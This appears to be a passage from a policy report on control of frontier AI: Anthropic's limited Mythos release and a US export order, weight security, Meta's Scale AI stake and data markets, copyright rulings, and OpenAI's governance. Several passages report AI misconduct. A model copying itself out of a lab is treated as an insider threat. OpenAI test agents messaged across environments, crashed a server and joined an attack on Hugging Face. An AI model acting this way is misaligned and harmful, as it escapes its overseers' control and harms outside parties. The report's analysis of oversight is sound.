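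Some security professionals thought governments had overreacted. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but said the response went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Even so, the test results justified a temporary restriction, because a model that turns known flaws into working attacks is most dangerous before those flaws are fixed, and the partners needed time to fix them.

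### Who could overrule Anthropic

Anthropic chose the partners. Its directors could have overruled its managers, and the cloud companies could have refused to offer the model. A hospital or foreign government that Anthropic left out had nobody to appeal to. Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over such work.

The White House tried to influence who got access to Mythos. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met officials there on 17 April while the administration was seeking wider access for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials later opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, citing security and a shortage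 of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic's June expansion was about twice the size of the one officials had opposed. The company said it had worked closely with the government beforehand, so officials may have changed their minds.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked at Anthropic. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm and shut off both models for every customer that night because it saw no other way to comply.

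According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, the order reportedly came after Amazon reported a way round the safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, one of its main cloud suppliers and a Glasswing partner. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

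Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some critics saw the order as another punishment for Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Others thought the company had invited the order by describing its product as dangerous. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised other developers to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

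The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It then lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

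The government could therefore stop access within hours, and for a few days it had a say in who got access back. But it had no established test for deciding whether a model was safe enough. Anthropic says officials should be able to block an unsafe release through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a process would need published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal. It should also cover the choice of early users, which Anthropic's proposal leaves out, because a company that is allowed to decide alone which hospitals and banks can protect themselves first has a public responsibility, even if it chooses well.

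### How long the advantage lasts

Other developers can reach the same abilities without stealing anything. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that by mid-May, five weeks after the announcement, outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. But Epoch AI found that the standard GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker than Mythos at writing exploits, and that some earlier comparisons had used tests too easy to separate the two models.

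A seven-month lead over the trend in April would have run out around November. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By November, Anthropic had a better model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the new model a score of 76% on one hacking test, compared with 62% for Mythos 5.1 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. The comparison with OpenAI is rough because the two companies' models faced different tasks. Mythos 5.2 also costs about a third as much to use as Mythos Preview did in April. One set of weights gives its owner an advantage for months, and keeping the lead for longer depends on training successors.

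Open-weight models shorten the period further. The best of them are some months behind the leading closed models, so an ability that only one company has in spring may be available to anyone the following year. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program, and doesn't show that those models could write the exploits.

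Rivals can also imitate a model through distillation, which means collecting its answers to many questions and training another model on them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fake accounts. Even at a thousand words per answer, the text would take up only about 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the trillion-weight model's file. A cap on outgoing data does little to prevent distillation because the company sells the answers.

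Distillation is limited because the imitator needs a capable model to start with and enough chips to train it, and cannot learn from answers the original model refuses to give. Limiting Mythos to known partners made both imitation and misuse harder. The wider release of Fable gave imitators more answers to copy, although its safeguards blocked the most dangerous ones.

Knowledge of how to train a model is even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation. An employee who moves to a competitor may take such knowledge without copying any files.

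Stolen weights are most valuable when the model is new. A criminal who stole Mythos in April could have attacked software before its owners had fixed it. A year later, the same file would be much less useful. Thiergart and colleagues worry about a longer-lasting benefit to thieves. If a model can do AI research by itself, a thief with enough chips could use it to develop the next one.

### Insiders and senior executives

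RAND's experts agreed that employees and other insiders are a significant risk, but protection against them begins only at SL3. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five grades, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for those who can reach the most sensitive systems. It requires two people to approve critical operations and bars anyone from entering the most secure areas alone. The draft also treats a model that might try to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider, and the cap on outgoing data would slow that too.

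Most of these measures assume that the people in charge are trustworthy. A chief executive could order staff to run a copy of the model without safeguards, or give a political ally access to it, without having to smuggle the weights out. Some researchers who study AI-enabled coups fear this kind of exclusive access and propose that security rules also bind senior executives.

RAND's higher levels partly address this problem. SL4 includes activity records that hardware protects from tampering, background checks on investors, and a security team with the authority to resist pressure from others in the company. SL5 requires supervision for everyone who has access. But in the SL5 draft, the person who certifies a secure site may be the company's chief security officer, whom a chief executive can usually dismiss. A rule requiring two people's approval is also weak if one of them works for the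 other.

Someone outside the chain of command, such as an independent director or a government inspector, therefore needs to see the records. A government inspector brings a different risk, because the state may want the model for itself. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets at home. An inspector should be able to read the access records and stop unauthorised use, but not to copy the weights.

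### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives up the power to choose who uses them. Supporters of open release see this as a check on private control, and the June order helps their case because Fable's customers lost the model in one evening. No company or government could have switched off an open-weight model running on the customers' own computers. A hospital not on Anthropic's list could also have used such a model to check its own software, and independent researchers could have studied it without permission.

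The main reply is that attackers would get the same model. They could remove its safeguards with further training, and the developer could never recall it. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, attackers could have begun searching for the same flaws as the partners long before anyone had fixed them. Open release also leaves other inequalities in place. A company with thousands of chips can run far more copies than a hospital, and users still depend on the developer to publish the next version.

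For hacking, much of this disagreement is about timing. Once the owners of important software have had time to fix vulnerabilities and several companies sell similar models, keeping the weights secret protects the developer's revenue more than it protects the public. But a developer will always have a commercial reason to say it is too early to stop keeping them secret, so an independent body should decide.

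Delay is less useful against other dangers. Anthropic also restricts the Mythos models because of their abilities in biology, and nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses in a few months the way a company can fix its software. Safely publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would depend on better vaccines, detection and controls on materials, which may take many years.

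## Meta's stake in Scale AI and control of training data

In June 2025 Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, which prepared training data for Meta and several of its competitors. Within days, some of those competitors were reportedly taking their work elsewhere.

### Five kinds of training data

Developers train a model in stages. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), compares these stages to a person's education. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. It is then trained on a smaller selection of code, mathematics and academic writing. In post-training, it first learns to imitate experts' answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a person or program scores the attempts.

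A supplier of post-training data may sell reinforcement-learning environments. Each includes a simulated workplace (such as a mock online shop), a task for the model to do there, and a way to check whether the model succeeded.

| Kind of data | Who holds it | Can others copy it? | Can others replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages and code | every large developer | yes | no need, since they already have it |
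| Licensed archives of news, pictures or journals | publishers and agencies | yes, once they have access, though perhaps not legally | partly, with other archives |
| Expert-written examples and graded tasks | data suppliers and the developers that pay them | yes, if someone leaks or resells them | yes, by hiring experts |
| Records of users' behaviour | the company that runs the service | only if the company sells or leaks them | partly, by paying people to do similar work |
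| Government and medical records | ministries, hospitals and insurers | only if the holder releases them | rarely |

Epoch AI expects developers to use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, Lawfare reports. Developers now pay high prices for other kinds of data. In China, a record of one user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420), and a record of a complete work task for about 10,000 yuan, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). When the founder of a profitable app company asked a friend at DeepSeek for advice on technical trends, the friend said to sell the app's data instead.

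The data market still has many suppliers. Cen and colleagues measured concentration by counting each company's documented ties. Ties involving data were as concentrated as if 38 companies had equal shares of them, and ties involving computing hardware as if 18 did. They counted large and small contracts equally, so concentration by revenue would probably be higher.

### What Meta bought

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, a price that valued the whole company at about $29 billion, according to RTÉ. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that the shares carry no votes. Meta also got priority access to Scale's data operations, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory but kept a seat on Scale's board.

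The Decoder (2025), citing CNBC, reported that Meta chose a minority stake to avoid the regulatory risk of a full takeover. American companies must notify the competition authorities before buying a large block of voting shares, but non-voting shares do not count towards the threshold for notification. The authorities can still challenge a purchase of non-voting shares if they learn of it another way.

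The deal worried Scale's other customers because a data supplier learns a lot about its clients' plans. For example, a developer that orders thousands of tax-accounting exercises is probably building a product for accountants. This is a commercial version of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. There is no public evidence that Meta saw a competitor's orders, but the possibility gave customers a reason to leave.

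### Where the customers went

Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to pay it $200 million in 2025, according to *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta's $14.3B stake* (Çelebi, 2025). It was soon talking to Scale's rivals about moving much of the work. Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly looking to pull back. OpenAI's finance chief at first said the company would keep working with Scale, but within days OpenAI confirmed it was phasing the work out. OpenAI says it decided this before Meta's investment, according to *OpenAI Begins 'Phasing Out' Scale AI, but It's Not Because of Meta* (Johnivan, 2025).

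Scale's customers had plenty of other suppliers to choose from. Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, compared with about $870 million for Scale. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade tasks, was valued at $10 billion by October 2025 and was discussing a valuation of $20 billion in August 2026. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), citing fundraising documents obtained by The Information, reports that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 91% of it from model developers. The valuation of AfterQuery, a newer supplier, reportedly rose from $300 million in April 2026 to $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*.

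Some of this growth would have happened without Meta's deal, because every developer was buying more post-training data, but it still shows how quickly a new supplier can grow. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so its customers are mostly buying experts' time, and an expert can work for another supplier the following week. Buyers can also test a supplier's data by training one version of a model with it and one without it, then drop the supplier if the data made no difference.

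Scale is still operating but has shrunk since the deal. It cut about 14% of its staff a month afterward and had roughly 1,300 full-time employees by mid-2026. In July it hired Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as CEO. Its business building AI applications for companies and governments was due to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026). In December Scale laid off dozens more people from the team that serves leading developers, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). That article still lists OpenAI and Google among the team's clients, so the two companies may not have cut ties with Scale completely. Scale is aiming for revenue of more than $1 billion this year.

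Meta did not get a secure supply of data either. It was also buying data from Mercor, but paused its work with the company after four terabytes of Mercor's data leaked. By June 2026, Meta had drafted some of its own engineers to label data, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026). *'Watching Really Smart People'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that in the same month Meta paused a programme that collected data from employees for AI training, after staff objected and private chats leaked.

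Meta may still be satisfied with the purchase, since one of RTÉ's sources said the main aim was to hire Wang. But the deal did not give Meta control over the supply of training data, because it drove away customers who could easily buy elsewhere. The Mercor leak suggests that developers are at greater risk of a shared supplier leaking their secrets than of it cutting them off.

### American data in Chinese models

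The US government restricts sales of chips to China but not sales of training data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The figure is third-hand, from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It also appears to conflict with Huxiu's estimate that Chinese spending on advanced data is at most about 2 billion yuan ($280 million), though the two may define the market differently.

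A small amount of good data can improve a model a lot. Mercor says it used 1,928 tasks to raise the success rate of a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, from 16% to 27% on 480 separate tasks. Mercor sells such tasks, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that Washington can stop sales of training data to Chinese developers under existing law. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026) reports that Representative Michael McCaul wants data companies to choose between Chinese customers and US government contracts. The choice would be easy for one American supplier, which got only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from China. Fenkell (2026) writes in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that Scale already refuses to sell to Chinese developers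 and wants others to do the same. A ban would cost Scale nothing and would hurt competitors such as Mercor. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office and find more Chinese clients.

A ban would probably slow Chinese developers for a while. Huxiu describes Chinese orders passing through so many subcontractors that only 5% of the data gets careful work and the rest is padding. But Chinese suppliers are raising money quickly. In September 2026, UniPat, less than a year old, was reportedly discussing a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors. China also has plenty of engineers and doctors who could write the tasks.

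### What copyright gives its owners

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Two judges in California applied this rule to AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them as a permanent library, and Alsup did not accept this as fair use.

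Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria thought training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing works. Other authors can therefore learn from the ruling what evidence they need.

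Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. It had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models, and the authors gained no say in how anyone uses the models. The settlement is about half what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX each month for chips, but it would bankrupt a start-up.

The clearest win for a rights holder came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a small company that had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use remains open, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). ROSS had closed in 2021, years before any court ruled on its fair use defense, saying the lawsuit by Westlaw's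 owner had stopped it from raising money.

Copyright could give rights holders more power than this. American courts can order a company to stop infringing and to destroy infringing copies. If a court decided that a model was such a copy, the rights holder could demand its withdrawal or set conditions for its use. No American court appears to have decided this about a large language model. A Munich court held OpenAI directly liable for infringement in both training and output, according to a document in the dataset of Cen and colleagues. That case concerned song lyrics, and a developer can block a model from reproducing particular songs without changing much else.

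So far, these American cases have given rights holders a claim to payment and some bargaining power, but no control over what models do. A publisher can write limits on use into a licence, but a developer will accept strict limits only if it needs that publisher's archive. Under Alsup's ruling, the developer could often buy a copy of a book and scan it instead.

### Data that competitors cannot buy

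Records of users' behaviour are harder to replace. A company that runs a coding assistant can see which suggestions programmers accept and how they fix the rest. More users produce more of this data, which can improve the product and attract more users. A competitor can pay programmers to do similar work, but a million tasks at $1,400 each would cost $1.4 billion.

Privacy law limits this advantage, and it has sometimes restricted companies more than copyright law has. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete the facial-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. Many business customers also forbid suppliers from training on their data.

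Governments and hospitals have the strongest position, because nobody can hire contractors to recreate a country's medical history. They can also let people use records without handing over a copy. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data from half a million volunteers, has researchers analyse most of it on its own platform, and can refuse a project or end a researcher's access.

Holding hospital records gives power over medical AI in particular, since a developer can build a very capable general model without them. The Chinese government is also trying to supply data to domestic developers, especially those working with state-backed industries and universities, according to Lawfare. Only law can stop a government from training a surveillance system on its own tax and police records, because no outside supplier can withhold them.

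### Models that produce their own data

A model can produce its own training data for problems whose answers a computer can check. It attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful methods more likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, without human examples of reasoning. The model's average score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

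This works well for mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can check the answers. It works less well for a medical consultation or a legal strategy, where experts disagree and the result may take years to appear. A model that trains on its own unchecked output can also repeat its errors and lose rarer knowledge. Experts will therefore still have work, but more of it will be writing tests and marking schemes rather than answers.

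Developers can also get data by distilling other companies' models, which means training their own models on the answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls distillation by Chinese developers a national security threat. War on the Rocks replies that every AI laboratory does it and that a ban is unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their rules on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers*. They can close suspicious accounts, which slows large-scale copying but doesn't recover the answers already collected.

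Training models on data they generate themselves weakens the position of publishers and companies like Scale. It strengthens the position of chip owners, because a model needs a lot of computing power to make millions of attempts.

### Proposals for sharing and licensing data

A data trust is a legal arrangement in which independent trustees manage data, or rights over it, for the people it concerns. Patients, for example, could authorise a trust to negotiate with developers for them. The trustees would have a legal duty to the patients, and could allow cancer research but refuse an insurer that wanted to predict who would fall ill. A British government review recommended such trusts in 2017, and the Open Data Institute ran pilots soon afterwards.

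Trusts make most sense for data that is hard to replace and that the trustees can keep on their own computers. A trust for novels that every developer already has would have little to withhold. A health trust should charge for access without granting exclusive rights. Independent auditors should check what leaves its computers, including trained models, which can memorise records.

The European Union has put a similar idea into law for health records. Under its European Health Data Space, public bodies will issue permits, mostly from 2029, for secondary uses such as research and training algorithms. Permit holders will have to work in a secure environment, and the law forbids using the data for advertising or to set someone's insurance terms. These rules control how people use the data, which the copyright cases have not done.

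The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to create a copyright exception for training AI on published works, along with technical standards that let individuals opt out. This would help new developers, who cannot afford a $1.5 billion settlement, but it would take away much of the bargaining power authors now have. A collective licence, with a published fee that rises with a developer's revenue, would pay authors without shutting out small companies. The money would be hard to divide fairly, because nobody can say how much one book contributed to a model.

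Governments should release non-sensitive records such as court decisions, maps and weather data in a usable form to everyone at once, because an exclusive deal would give one developer an advantage that competitors could not buy. Competition authorities should also require companies to notify them of large non-voting stakes in data suppliers. The Scale case did little lasting harm because customers could switch to other suppliers, but if a developer took a similar stake in the only holder of a country's medical images, its competitors would have no other supplier.

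## OpenAI: a nonprofit's control over a commercial company

A nonprofit owns about a quarter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, but appoints all of its directors. Meta, by contrast, has no votes at Scale AI despite owning almost half of it. The nonprofit's board has had legal control of OpenAI's business from the start. In November 2023 it used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned four days later.

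### The original design

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, pledged $30 million and got a board seat. Donations did not cover the cost of the research.

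In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and a reported $10 billion more in 2023.

Investors had no say in choosing directors. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. On paper, the board could dismiss the managers and withhold the most powerful system from Microsoft, the largest investor. It would decide when OpenAI had built AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI.

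### The firing and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The outside directors were the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of CSET, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no details. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

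On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had not dismissed Altman for malfeasance or because of the company's safety practices, which left them with no clear reason. The directors also approached Anthropic that weekend about a merger, but no merger followed.

On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight in California, Microsoft's Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company.

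By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined. D'Angelo was the only director to stay.

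### Why the power to dismiss failed

Nobody had shown that the directors lacked the right to dismiss Altman, but they could have kept their seats and ended up controlling very little. The company's value lay mostly in its staff and in models that ran on Microsoft's computers. The staff could leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce agreements that prevent this. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, and Nadella said publicly that week that Microsoft could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared.

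Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without him.

The directors weakened their position by giving staff no evidence and having no permanent successor ready. Some employees might have stayed if given a convincing reason, and nobody knows how many would have moved to Microsoft. The outcome is therefore strong evidence that a board needs its staff's support to remove a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence that no board could have succeeded.

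The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The firm also concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

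Toner said two months later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. Her account is compatible with the review's finding, because a part-time board depends on the chief executive for most of what it knows about safety. A loss of trust can therefore stop the board from supervising safety even if no particular product worries it.

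### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and give it shares in return. Investors wanted a simpler company, and a funding round led by the Japanese firm SoftBank required a restructuring by the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, pressed it to change the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

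The restructuring took effect that October. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth $130 billion, and will get more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. The nonprofit gained wealth it could begin to spend at once, but gave up its claim to all returns above the caps if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

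The Foundation's holdings were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the Foundation's 26% stake would have shrunk to about 22% if all of that money bought new shares.

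A smaller stake does not weaken the Foundation's control, which comes from a separate class of shares, Class N. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), its agreement with OpenAI, gives the holder of these shares the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It also gives the Foundation the power to remove them, but the word "sole" is missing there. Other shareholders may therefore be able to dismiss a director, though they could not choose the replacement. The company needs the Foundation's written approval for:

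- changing its mission or its governance guidelines
- selling the company or its main assets
- issuing more Class N shares or, in most cases, creating other shares that carry votes on directors
- changing its charter in a way that would particularly harm the Foundation's Class N rights

A public benefit corporation's directors normally have to balance profit against its public purpose, but OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The Foundation may give up its Class N shares if its own board chooses to.

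### What the attorneys general can enforce

California's agreement is a signed contract that OpenAI cannot end without the attorney general's consent. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has a general duty to protect charitable assets in the state.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection in return for similar commitments. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She could sue the Foundation's directors if they neglected the mission. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arose.

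The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan, but he has no veto and would have to persuade a judge to block the plan. A court could easily tell whether OpenAI had published its annual report or moved its headquarters out of California. Deciding whether directors had released a model for the mission or for money would be much harder, especially since the same release may serve both.

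The public cannot sue to enforce the mission, but shareholders of a public benefit corporation can if they own at least 2% of it or, once it is listed on a stock exchange, at least $2 million in shares. Few investors would sue, because enforcing the mission could reduce the company's profits.

### Who decides on a release

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. It may demand more safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's standards.

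The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had also held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back. He did not explain which risks had prompted the delays, so it is hard to tell how much the company gave up.

The agreement with California calls the committee's power an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. A separate contract between the Foundation and the company sets out the details, but OpenAI has not published it. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the committee must approve every release or whether releases go ahead unless it stops them. They also do not know how far its approval covers training and testing.

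In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, but they did not understand how serious this was. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole some of its internal passwords and private code. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

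A power to block releases could not have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

OpenAI's strongest promises about development are also voluntary. The Preparedness Framework covers models in internal use and commits OpenAI to stop developing any model that reaches the "critical" level of capability, the most dangerous, until suitable safeguards are in place. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, but the Frontier Governance Framework omits the promise to stop development and mostly covers models released to customers. OpenAI did pause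 some work on its Astra model in August, after finding that the model might have reached the critical level for hacking.

### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman is a member of both. For the Foundation to overrule the company, most of its directors would have to reverse a position they had taken, or at least accepted, as company directors.

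The agreements required Kolter to stay off the company's board and gave the Foundation a year to appoint another director who would also stay off it. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on making AI follow human intentions until 2021 and now advises a US government centre that tests AI models. Christiano joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The Foundation says he will take no part in the government's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

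In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that joining the board does not mean he endorses OpenAI's safety practices.

His appointment matters more on the committee than on the board. Kolter and Christiano have two of the board's 11 votes, far too few to remove a company director. The committee had four members at the time of the restructuring. If the other three have stayed, Kolter and Christiano now have two of its five votes and need only one more to halt a release.

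Six of the ten directors serving before Christiano joined had commercial links to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a large customer. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the first year, puts Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. The company must have a majority of independent directors, but its board decides who counts as independent.

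### Microsoft's rights today

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, a stake then worth about $135 billion, according to Microsoft (2025). The funding round of March 2026 would have reduced this to about 23%, on the same assumption as for the Foundation's stake. Microsoft cannot appoint directors. Its influence comes mainly from its contracts with OpenAI, which the two companies rewrote in April 2026, according to Microsoft (2026).

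| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | to 2032, exclusive until AGI | to 2032, non-exclusive |
| Other cloud companies | OpenAI could offer only some products through them | OpenAI can offer all products through any cloud, but normally on Microsoft's first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | a share of revenue until experts confirmed AGI | the same share until 2030, up to a total cap |

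The share is 20%, according to a CNBC report cited by Quartz (2026). OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's board could have ended Microsoft's rights to new technology by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. These terms removed that power, because Microsoft's licence now also covers models built after AGI. It is unclear whether the safety committee could make Microsoft withdraw a model it had already licensed.

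If the board dismissed Altman today, it would depend less on Microsoft than it did in 2023, because OpenAI now rents computing power from several other companies. Staff could still leave, and more competitors could afford to hire them. The board could stick to a decision to delay a model much more easily than a decision to dismiss him, because employees would keep their jobs and their chief executive.

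### Musk's lawsuit

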